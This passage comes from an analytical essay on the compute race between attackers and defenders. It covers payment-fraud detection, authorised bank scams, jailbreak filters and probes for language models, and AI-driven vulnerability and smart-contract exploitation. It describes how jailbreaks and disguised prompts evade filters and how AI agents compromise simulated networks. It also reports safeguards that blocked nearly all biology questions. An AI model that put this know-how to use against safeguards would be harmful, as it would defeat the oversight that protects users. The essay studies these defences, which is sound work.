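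The simulated attacker has general information about how the detector works but can't see inside it. It may have some fixed facts about the card, but it can't see or change past payments on the card or at the shop's payment terminal. If a payment is refused, the attacker may lose the card. It doesn't have to make a purchase look normal to people, because investigators see only the few payments that the system rates most suspicious.

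The researchers used three kinds of data: a simulation of customers and payment terminals, about 250,000 real European card payments from September 2013, and a set of artificial classification problems. They tested two detectors, a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote) and a neural network, each combined with a rule that refused payments with extreme values. The table shows the average success rate over all attempts so far, in percent.

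| Data and attacker's position | Attempts | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, attacker controls everything | 300 | 15 | 72 |
| | 1,000 | 37 | 86 |
| | 4,000 | 75 | 89 |
| Simulation, card and terminal histories unknown | 300 | 24 | 80 |
| | 1,000 | 25 | 93 |
| | 4,000 | 28 | 97 |
| Real payments, half the data unknown and a quarter fixed | 300 | 46 | 88 |
| | 1,000 | 57 | 94 |
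| | 4,000 | 64 | 96 |

The rows with unknown histories are the most realistic for a thief with a stolen card. In those rows, the neural network let nearly everything through, while the random forest still stopped about three quarters of attempts after 4,000 tries. The two detectors were about equally good at catching the simulation's ordinary fraud (81% and 82%), so a company that compared them only on past fraud would not see this difference.

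This may be a concern for companies that replace decision trees with neural networks, as Ant has done. Ant's test is somewhat reassuring because it ran for four months against real criminals. However, the new model checked no more than about 30% of payments, so criminals had less reason to adapt to it than they will if Ant uses it for all payments.

The success rates of FRAUD-RLA may not carry over to a working payment system. Half the payments in the training data were fraudulent. In practice fraud is rare and a detector has to avoid false alarms, which could make it easier to fool. But a real system could also be harder to fool, because the simulated detectors assessed each attempt separately. A system like Ant's or Stripe's also checks for connections between attempts, and might stop the attacker long before the 300th.

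### Why probing is expensive

An attacker who tests malware on a private copy of an antivirus program loses almost nothing when a version fails, but every test of a card payment is also an attempted fraud. About 228 of the first 300 attempts against the random forest with unknown histories failed. If each failure cost the attacker a card worth $10, an invented figure, the total would be $2,280 for those 300 attempts and about $29,000 for 4,000 attempts.

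The attacker needs very little compute. FRAUD-RLA uses two neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, small enough to train on any laptop. The detector at Ant uses far more compute per decision than the attacker, so the asymmetry is the reverse of the one in the general argument. Making compute a thousand times cheaper would barely help the attacker, who is limited by a lack of cards and information.

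Compute would help an attacker more if they had a realistic copy of the detector to practise on. Training one requires a large set of labelled payments similar to the bank's own, which Lunghi and colleagues consider hard to obtain. Some earlier attacks were designed for criminals who had infected the victim's device with malware and could read the card's history. They could then imitate the customer, but infecting each device takes much more work than buying a card number.

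Fraudsters learn from refusals. In one example from Ant, a fraudster whose payment failed tried a different card on the same device. After another refusal, the fraudster changed both card and device but kept the same internet address. The third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. In the histories that Ant's researchers linked to this kind of evasion, 96% of follow-up attempts were at the same merchant, and the typical gap was 4.8 minutes. In the other histories, the figures were 71% and 22.8 hours. Rapid probing therefore leaves evidence, although the system in this example didn't act on it in time.

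Fraudsters can also build a payment history of their own, even if they can't change someone else's. Ant's researchers describe "account nurturing", in which criminals make routine-looking payments from an account before misusing it. This makes payment history, the defender's best evidence, less reliable. But the criminals have to spend time and make real purchases, and they lose the benefit of both if the company closes the account.

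### Remedies after the first decision

A payment company can ask the cardholder for extra authentication, such as a one-time passcode sent by text message, instead of settling a doubtful case within 250 milliseconds. A thief with only the card number can't provide the passcode. But criminals now often trick people into revealing it, then use it for a purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance says passcodes and similar checks have still reduced the average loss. Across all types of card fraud, the average loss fell from £410 per case in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

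Merchants can also check for fraud after a payment. A shoe seller can hold a parcel for a day while a slower check runs, but a seller of game downloads usually can't delay delivery. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch describes models that predict whether a payment will lead to a fraud warning or a dispute, so the business can refund it before the cardholder complains. Once Stripe detects fraud with one payment method, it also flags the device and IP address for other methods across its network.

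If these checks fail, the cardholder can usually get the money back. British customers received full refunds in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases, according to Take Five's *Over 600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025*. The bank or merchant still bears the loss, but the disputed payment becomes a labelled example for training the next model. Google gets no such example when its phone detector misses a scam call.

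British card fraud fell from 0.084% of spending in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025. Compute became much cheaper for both sides during those years, so the fall is weak evidence against the idea that cheaper compute must favour attackers. It is weak because new authentication rules and other changes also affected the figures, and criminals could switch to other kinds of fraud.

### Payments that the victim authorises

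In an authorised payment scam, a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. The account holder uses their own device and passes every identity check. Victims usually pay by bank transfer, so the protections for disputed card payments don't apply. Instant transfers normally arrive within seconds, which lets the criminal quickly move the money on.

The table combines annual figures from UK Finance with its results for the first half of 2026, as reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised fraud here includes fraud with cards, cheques and remote banking, and cards account for 99% of cases.

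| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses | £744.2m | £703.4m | £343.5m |
| Unauthorised cases | 3.44 million | 3.81 million | 1.64 million |
| Authorised losses | £484.0m | £576.4m | £316.0m |
| Authorised cases | 231,474 | 248,070 | 138,345 |

In the first half of 2026, authorised losses were 22% higher than a year earlier, while unauthorised losses were 2% lower. The average authorised case in 2025 cost about £2,300, more than twelve times the average unauthorised case. Some of the investment and romance scams in these figures began years before the victims reported them, so the increase isn't an exact measure of recent crime. But it fits the idea that criminals are moving away from the payments banks are best at checking. In 2025, banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised fraud.

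Whether a bank can recognise an authorised scam depends on what the victim believes. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier but receives a criminal's account details. A bank can often catch this by comparing the name the customer typed with the name on the account, which takes almost no compute. The share of authorised scam losses that came from such redirection scams, including those in which criminals pose as the police or a bank, fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025.

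Name checks don't help when the victim intends to pay the recipient, who is a scammer offering, for example, a fake investment. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Victims who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings, and scammers often start by asking for small sums. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments each. The early payments make the recipient look familiar, so later, larger ones may seem less unusual. Scammers can therefore get victims to alter their own payment history, which a thief with a stolen card can't do.

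If the payment record looks normal, banks need evidence from elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text. Social networks, phone companies or a call detector on the victim's phone may therefore pick up signs of a scam before the bank does. Mobile networks in Britain already send some warning signals to banks in real time. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

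People can also notice things that are missing from the payment data. In April 2025, two customers told staff at a British bank branch that they had paid roofers £16,000 and that the roofers now wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested two men. Conversations like this take minutes, so banks can have them about only a small share of payments, and customers who bank by app may never speak to anyone.

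Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving institutions share the cost, so the receiving one also has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation that found the policy and related measures reduced fraud losses in their first year. UK Finance's rising totals don't necessarily contradict this, because they include international payments and larger companies that the scheme doesn't cover. Victims got back 65% of all authorised losses in the first half of 2026, but much of that money came from the banks rather than the scammers.

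## Small filters in front of large language models

An AI company can't take back dangerous instructions once its chatbot has given them to someone. Companies train their models to refuse requests for such instructions, but jailbreaks often get past that training. Many companies therefore add a filter, a separate detector that checks each prompt before it reaches the model. Part of the appeal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is that when someone finds a new jailbreak, changing the filter is much cheaper than retraining the model.

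The filter has to use little compute, because it checks every request and nearly all requests are harmless. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a filter as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of each answer. The user also has to wait for the filter before the first word of the answer appears. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) add in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a company with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model wouldn't need the model, because the filter could answer the questions.

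### The filtering theorem

Ball and colleagues proved that this difference in computing power can make reliable prompt filtering impossible. Their theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are problems that are quick to create but take at least a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many processors. Cryptographers have good candidates, but nobody has proved them secure.

Let *M* be a language model that takes up to about *t* steps to produce each token, and let *G* be a program that writes innocent prompts. *G* has to be able to write a great variety of them. The theorem then has the form

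for every *M* and *G*, there exist *M*′ and *G*′ such that, for every fast filter *F*, three things hold.

*M*′ is another language model, somewhat slower than *M*, and *G*′ is a program that writes adversarial prompts. The three things are:

- *M*′ answers almost all of *G*'s prompts exactly as *M* would.
- For any request in a given set of harmful ones, *G*′ can write a prompt that makes *M*′ respond almost exactly as *M* would to the open request.
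- *F* can barely do better than chance at telling the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G*. If it blocks the harmful ones, it must block nearly as large a share of the innocent ones.

In the theorem, "there exist *M*′ and *G*′" comes before "for every *F*", so a single pair defeats all fast filters, including any that a developer designs after studying that pair. If the order were reversed, each filter would have some weakness, but the developer might be able to fix it with a new filter. The theorem shows only that *M*′ exists, not that every language model has undetectable harmful prompts, so Quanta Magazine's headline overstates the result.

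The result depends on the compute gap because a model that can spend *t* steps can solve a time-lock puzzle that a fast filter can't. "Fast" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were 10¹², the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps. The result doesn't cover a filter that always takes a tenth as long as the model, because *t*/10 eventually exceeds *t*^ε. More processors wouldn't help a fast filter, because the puzzle's steps have to happen one after another, so the theorem is more about delay than about FLOPs.

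Ball and colleagues concede that their *M*′ may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Quanta Magazine reports that later work found this kind of weakness in the filters of several deployed chatbots.

Still, a filter on prompts is rarely the only defense. The theorem doesn't show how to bypass the model's own training, because if *M* refuses a harmful request, *M*′ will almost always refuse the disguised version too. A service can also refuse any prompt that its filter can't interpret. This would stop attacks that look strange, but not the prompts in the theorem, which look ordinary.

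Checking the model's answers is a stronger remedy. Ball and colleagues also proved that output filters can fail, even when they run for longer than the model, but the proof requires a standard of harm that neither the filter nor the model can consult. They acknowledge that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. Instructions for making a weapon are easier to identify if the filter can read them.

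### Anthropic's first classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow, which might permit a recipe for mustard but forbid one for mustard gas. A language model uses the rules to write thousands of example conversations, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on these. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

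In the prototype, the classifiers were versions of the same model they guarded, so there was no compute gap. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a subject. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

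The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations (19 of the 5,000 sampled).

These experiments give mixed evidence on whether less compute makes a filter easier to fool. The trained Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had only instructed to act as a filter. But when Sharma and colleagues trained models of five sizes the same way, the larger ones consistently did better. A developer can therefore make up for a smaller model with better training, but a larger model with the same training would do better still.

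In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week. By its count, 339 people got past at least one of eight questions, and together they spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the contest favoured attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

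### Reusing the large model's computation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that judging prompts and answers separately was a weakness, because an answer can look harmless without its prompt. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. The combined classifier needed 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it, in the same kind of cascade that antivirus software uses. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

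A probe is a tiny detector that uses the guarded model's own activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

*p* = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations, training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion FLOPs per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

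The probe's verdict depends on far more computation than the probe itself performs. The 27-billion-parameter model uses about 54 billion FLOPs per token, which the service needs anyway to produce an answer. The filtering theorem concerns filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't rule out a reliable probe, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists either.

Because the probe gives a score after every token, it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by training it on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't flag a whole answer. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, in which nobody had designed the jailbreaks to fool the probe. The best probe missed about 1.4% of successful jailbreaks, nearly as few as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked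 better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Compute relative to the first system (%) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
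| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged fewer than 1% of those for refusal. Anthropic says the system would add roughly 1% to the compute of running Claude Opus 4. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its model, that is $10 million, compared with $237 million at the earlier rate of 23.7%. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Relative to the first system in the table, the drop is about a third.

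The evidence that compute fell is much stronger than the evidence that robustness rose. If the last system were as vulnerable as the one with two classifiers in sequence, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it had the first system's rate of serious vulnerabilities, the chance would have been about 12%. The guarded models also differed, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards along the way. Still, there is no sign that cutting compute by 96% made the system easier to break.

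The result also depends on who does the testing. Testers in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours on the last system, and none in the version with two classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme broke the two-classifier version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind tested probes on a harder problem, recognising prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts can closely resemble questions from someone defending a network. The probes classified only the prompts, while Anthropic's system also checks the answers.

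Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with language models instructed to act as filters. The table shows how often three of the detectors were wrong, in percent.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | Simple probe | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1 | 11.4 | 6.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
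| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1 | 99.1 | 3.0 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7 | 70.5 | 2.4 |
| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 20.7 | 47.6 | 42.5 |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole text, and a short harmful request hardly changes the average over hundreds of thousands of words. The improved probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score. The researchers could also have trained a probe on long prompts, but that would have taken 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. As with Google's RETVec, a better design reduced the need for extra compute.

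On a combined measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, Flash had an error of 2.04%, the improved probe 2.64%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.71%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as either language model. When the researchers used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

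The last row of the table is the most worrying for defenders. When a language model had rewritten attacks to disguise them, the improved probe missed twice as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense. A cascade can't fully fix this, because Flash never sees a disguised attack that the probe confidently clears. Flash also missed a fifth of these attacks, so more compute alone would not have solved the problem. Google has nevertheless deployed probes in Gemini as one defense among several.

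### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

A company can also make a small filter harder to fool by setting it to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", and its largest yet was for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. An attacker then has to make a harmful request look entirely innocent, but the filter also blocks many honest users. Anthropic says that at launch the filters blocked almost all questions about biology, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

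To make false alarms less disruptive, Anthropic passed many flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic says the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users encountered them far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that refusals and substitutions prevented independent testers from fully evaluating the model, and that the substitution rate reached 100% on one benchmark.

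Anthropic also uses access controls and offline monitoring. The monitoring can take longer than a filter because no user is waiting, and it can catch people while they are still looking for a jailbreak. An attacker who needed anywhere near the 198,000 attempts that testers made on the probe system would leave a long record to examine, unless they spread the attempts over many accounts.

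## The search for software flaws, where defenders are not short of time

A chatbot's filter has to judge each prompt while the user waits, but a software company can search its own code for weeks before releasing it. The company can use the largest models available and read every line, and one fix can protect all its customers. If attackers still have the advantage here, the reason can't be that defenders have too little compute for each decision.

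A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its makers didn't intend, such as reveal a list of passwords. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. If an attacker knows about a vulnerability but the software's makers and users don't, it is a zero-day. Once the makers learn of it, they can publish a patch, a small update that removes the flaw.

### When both sides search harder

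Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who gains when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding vulnerabilities. They used a contest success function, a formula that converts the two sides' investments into the attacker's expected success. They measured success as the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to have, rather than as a chance of winning, which many such formulas use.

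Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes *D*, also at random. For any flaw that the attacker finds, the chance that the defender has missed it is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

*A* · (*N* − *D*)/*N*

where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker expects 10 × 90% = 9 zero-days. If both sides search five times as hard and find 50 each, the attacker expects 50 × 50% = 25, so the extra search has helped the attacker. But if both find 90, the number falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, it is zero.

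When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of the flaws it finds. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, extra effort by the attacker mainly turns up ones that the defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because growing effort on both sides helps offense first and defense later.

The expected number of zero-days can make defenders look safer than they are, because an attacker may need only one. The table also gives the chance that the attacker has at least one, assuming each side independently has the same chance of finding each of the 100 flaws.

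| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Fixing 90% of the flaws barely helps against an attacker who needs only one and searches equally hard. But some attacks need several. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. If an attack needed any four of the 100 flaws, and both sides found 99%, the attacker would have less than a 2% chance of finding four that the defender had missed.

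The same formula gives the offense-defense balance. To expect one zero-day, the attacker has to find *N*/(*N* − *D*) flaws. When *N* is 100, the attacker has to find 2 flaws if the defender has found 50, which is a twenty-fifth of the defender's effort. The attacker has to find 10 if the defender has found 90, and 100 if the defender has found 99, which is slightly more than the defender's effort.

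Defenders catch up in this model because the number of flaws to find is limited. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with missile defense, where doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through. A scam filter seems closer to the missile case, because scammers can always write another message and the filter can't fix messages in advance, as defenders can fix flaws. If the filter catches 99% of 1,000 scams, 10 get through. If scammers send twice as many and the provider doubles its total compute to give each message the same scrutiny, 20 get through.

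### Whether software runs out of flaws

The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' finds are unrelated, each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last, and no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested changes to these assumptions and found that the basic pattern held with either overlapping finds or diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns delay the defender's gains but don't prevent them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each month's search finds 90% of those that remain, so the first month finds 90, the second 9 and the third about 1. If both sides search at this rate, the attacker's chance of having a zero-day is over 99.9% after one month, but it falls to 63% after two and 10% after three.

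The defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws. If each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws at random, the attacker can expect to have 25 zero-days, which are flaws the defender missed. If both use the same AI model and this raises the overlap to 80% of the attacker's finds, the attacker has only 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised search tools might produce more overlap than people do. Before releasing a program, a software company can try to benefit from this by checking it with the models that attackers are likely to use. This works less well against an attacker with a private model or an unusual method.

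The assumption that no new flaws appear is the least realistic. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that companies keep adding functions and changing code, and that even security fixes can introduce vulnerabilities. Suppose updates add 10 flaws a month, and the defender then finds a share *s* of all the flaws present. The number left after each search settles at

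10 · (1 − *s*)/*s*

This comes to 10 flaws if the defender finds half, about 1 if it finds 90%, and 0.1 if it finds 99%. The defender can therefore keep the number low without ever finding every flaw, but it has to search almost exhaustively after every update. It also has to finish each search before release, or attackers could find the new flaws first.

Defenders are finding many flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Defenders could be clearing a backlog, or the backlog could be so large that a thousand fixes hardly reduce it. It would be better evidence of a shrinking backlog if teams working separately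 were starting to find the same flaws, or if equally hard searches were finding fewer.

Earlier evidence suggests that software once had many more flaws than attackers and defenders had found. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers were unlikely to rediscover a vulnerability that a defender had found, which would make defensive searching nearly useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the most sophisticated later analysis supported this claim but didn't settle it. Their model produces Rescorla's result when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws. It is still unclear how far AI has moved them beyond that point.

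### Spending more tokens than the attacker

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from finding out about the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimated it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt, which cost about $12,500 with Mythos. The models were still making progress as they approached that limit.

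In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig concluded from these figures that if a model keeps finding exploits for as long as someone pays for tokens, a defender has to spend more tokens looking for them than attackers will. Breunig compared this to cryptocurrency, where success depends on the amount of computation. Here both attackers and defenders must spend computation, whereas the puzzles proposed for email would have required it only from senders.

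Breunig expects software companies to add a separate "hardening" stage, in which AI searches finished code for exploits until the budget runs out. The budget needed would depend on what an exploit is worth to attackers, so cheaper tokens would not reduce it. Companies that use the same open-source software could share the cost, although popular software is a more valuable target.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender has to find nearly all the flaws, and the attacker's budget doesn't change how many there are. The rule of outspending the attacker therefore doesn't follow from the model. A defender who has found 50 of 100 flaws has put in 25 times as much effort as an attacker who has found 2, yet the attacker can still expect one of those 2 to be a zero-day, a flaw the defender missed. If the defender has fixed every flaw, the attacker won't find another, however much they spend.

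AISI's test is also weak evidence that a model would keep finding new flaws in code that experts had already searched thoroughly. The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had planted a route through it. The attack wasn't particularly cheap either. The ten attempts with Mythos cost $125,000, or about $42,000 per success, while 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $4,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

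The structure of a network can matter more than how much each side spends. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs": an attacker can use any one of several paths, but every step on that path has to work. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally difficult, a 30% success rate would imply that Mythos completed each one about 96% of the time. A defender who cut this to 90% would reduce the chance of completing the whole path to 3.4%. But an attacker who could try ten such paths would again have about a 30% chance of completing at least one. Small improvements at each step can therefore stop an attack if the defender makes them on every path.

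By December, attacks of this kind had become far cheaper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route. Both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attempt with Mythos in April, on an easier network, cost 250 times as much.

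A defender could run the same kind of test every week for $2,600 a year, at $50 a test, assuming that the fastest run is typical and the defender has access to a suitable model. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer, whether attacker or defender, might not get the same results. After the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to reconsider their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

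### What an exploit earns

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. They make it easier to compare the money on each side, because a flaw is worth roughly the amount someone could take by exploiting it. An attacker can often read the code and test an exploit privately on a copy of the blockchain.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a language model tools for examining a smart contract. The model writes an exploit, and A1 runs it on a copy of the blockchain. If the exploit makes no money, A1 returns the error messages and the model tries again, for up to five attempts. The researchers tested six models on 36 contracts that real attackers had exploited. At least one model succeeded on 26 of them, and all 432 runs cost $335 in total. The exploits would have taken $9.33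 million, although $8.59 million of that came from a single contract.

Each additional attempt helped less. On average, the second raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points and the fifth by 2.8. The choice of model mattered more. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded 37.5% of the time within two attempts, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 25% after five. This is some evidence against Breunig's assumption that spending more on the same model keeps producing exploits, though a determined attacker could make far more than five attempts.

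Gervais and Zhou then modelled a race between attackers and defenders who use the same AI at the same cost. Each scan of a contract costs *c*, a share *ρ* of contracts have an exploitable flaw, and each side has an equal chance of finding it first. If the exploit is worth *V*, the attacker takes all of it, while the defender receives a reward, or bug bounty, equal to a share *b*. The expected profits per scan are

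attacker: *ρV*/2 − *c*

defender: *ρbV*/2 − *c*

They set *c* at $3, *ρ* at 0.1% and *b* at 10%. The attacker breaks even when *V* = 2*c*/*ρ* = $6,000, and the defender when *V* = 2*c*/(*bρ*) = $60,000. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the assumed 10% bounty, because both sides pay the same for compute.

The difference can grow as the race continues. An attacker who takes $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a defender who earns a $10,000 bounty can pay for only 3,300. But the defender in this model is an outsider hunting for bounties. A contract's owner could lose the full *V*, so *b* is effectively 1, and an owner who scans before publishing doesn't have to race anyone. By the same simplified arithmetic, the owner's scan is worthwhile when *V* exceeds *c*/*ρ* = $3,000, half the attacker's threshold.

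Cheaper compute lowers these thresholds but leaves the ratio between them the same. In later research by Anthropic, AI agents also attacked smart contracts in simulation. The average scan cost $1.22, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) that quotes the research. At that cost, the attacker would break even at $2,440, the bounty hunter at $24,400 and the owner at $1,220. Attackers could profitably target smaller contracts, and more owners would have reason to scan theirs.

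Defenders often have time even after a contract is public. For 19 of the contracts, Gervais and Zhou worked out how long the flaw had existed before the theft. Half had existed for more than 24 days and 83% for more than an hour. They estimated that o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of finding an exploit before the real attacker if it started at once, and 21% if it started a week late. The abstract describes a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but only the second range accounts for the chance that the model never finds an exploit. Attackers who also had A1 would probably strike sooner than the historical ones did.

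A cheap model can now earn an attacker nearly as much as an expensive one. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested newer models on 200 past exploits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million, and DeepSeek V4 took $44.7 million. Using DeepSeek V4 to detect flaws cost about 5 cents per contract. The agents typically worked on a flaw for many steps without earning anything, often confirmed the method with a small test transaction, then took most of the money within a few steps.

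### The cost of protecting everything

The closest version of the compute argument in this field comes from *Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper observes that automated security tools used to need little computation, which let defenders run them everywhere, but the most capable AI increasingly needs a lot. If this continues, defenders may be unable to afford the best models across all their systems, while an attacker can afford to use one on a single target.

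This depends heavily on the year, judging by the prices of AISI's tests. For a company with 1,000 systems, an attempt on each at $12,500 would cost $12.5 million, while an attacker could try one system for $12,500. At the later price of $50, the company would pay $50,000. A newer, more expensive model might bring the problem back until its price fell too. The risk is therefore greatest just after a new capability appears, when only a few attackers and defenders can afford it.

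Cheaper attacks also expose organisations that used to be unprofitable to attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that human attackers have had to choose between concentrating on one valuable target and using one method on millions of ordinary ones. Suppose 200 small firms use the same obscure program, and an attacker could make $100 from each. The attacker wouldn't pay an expert $50,000 to find a flaw worth $20,000, but would profit if an AI model could find it for $500.

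Murphy and Stone worry most about these organisations, which they call "trailing-edge". Such firms run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Low spending on security may have made sense when skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (proof of identity in addition to a password).

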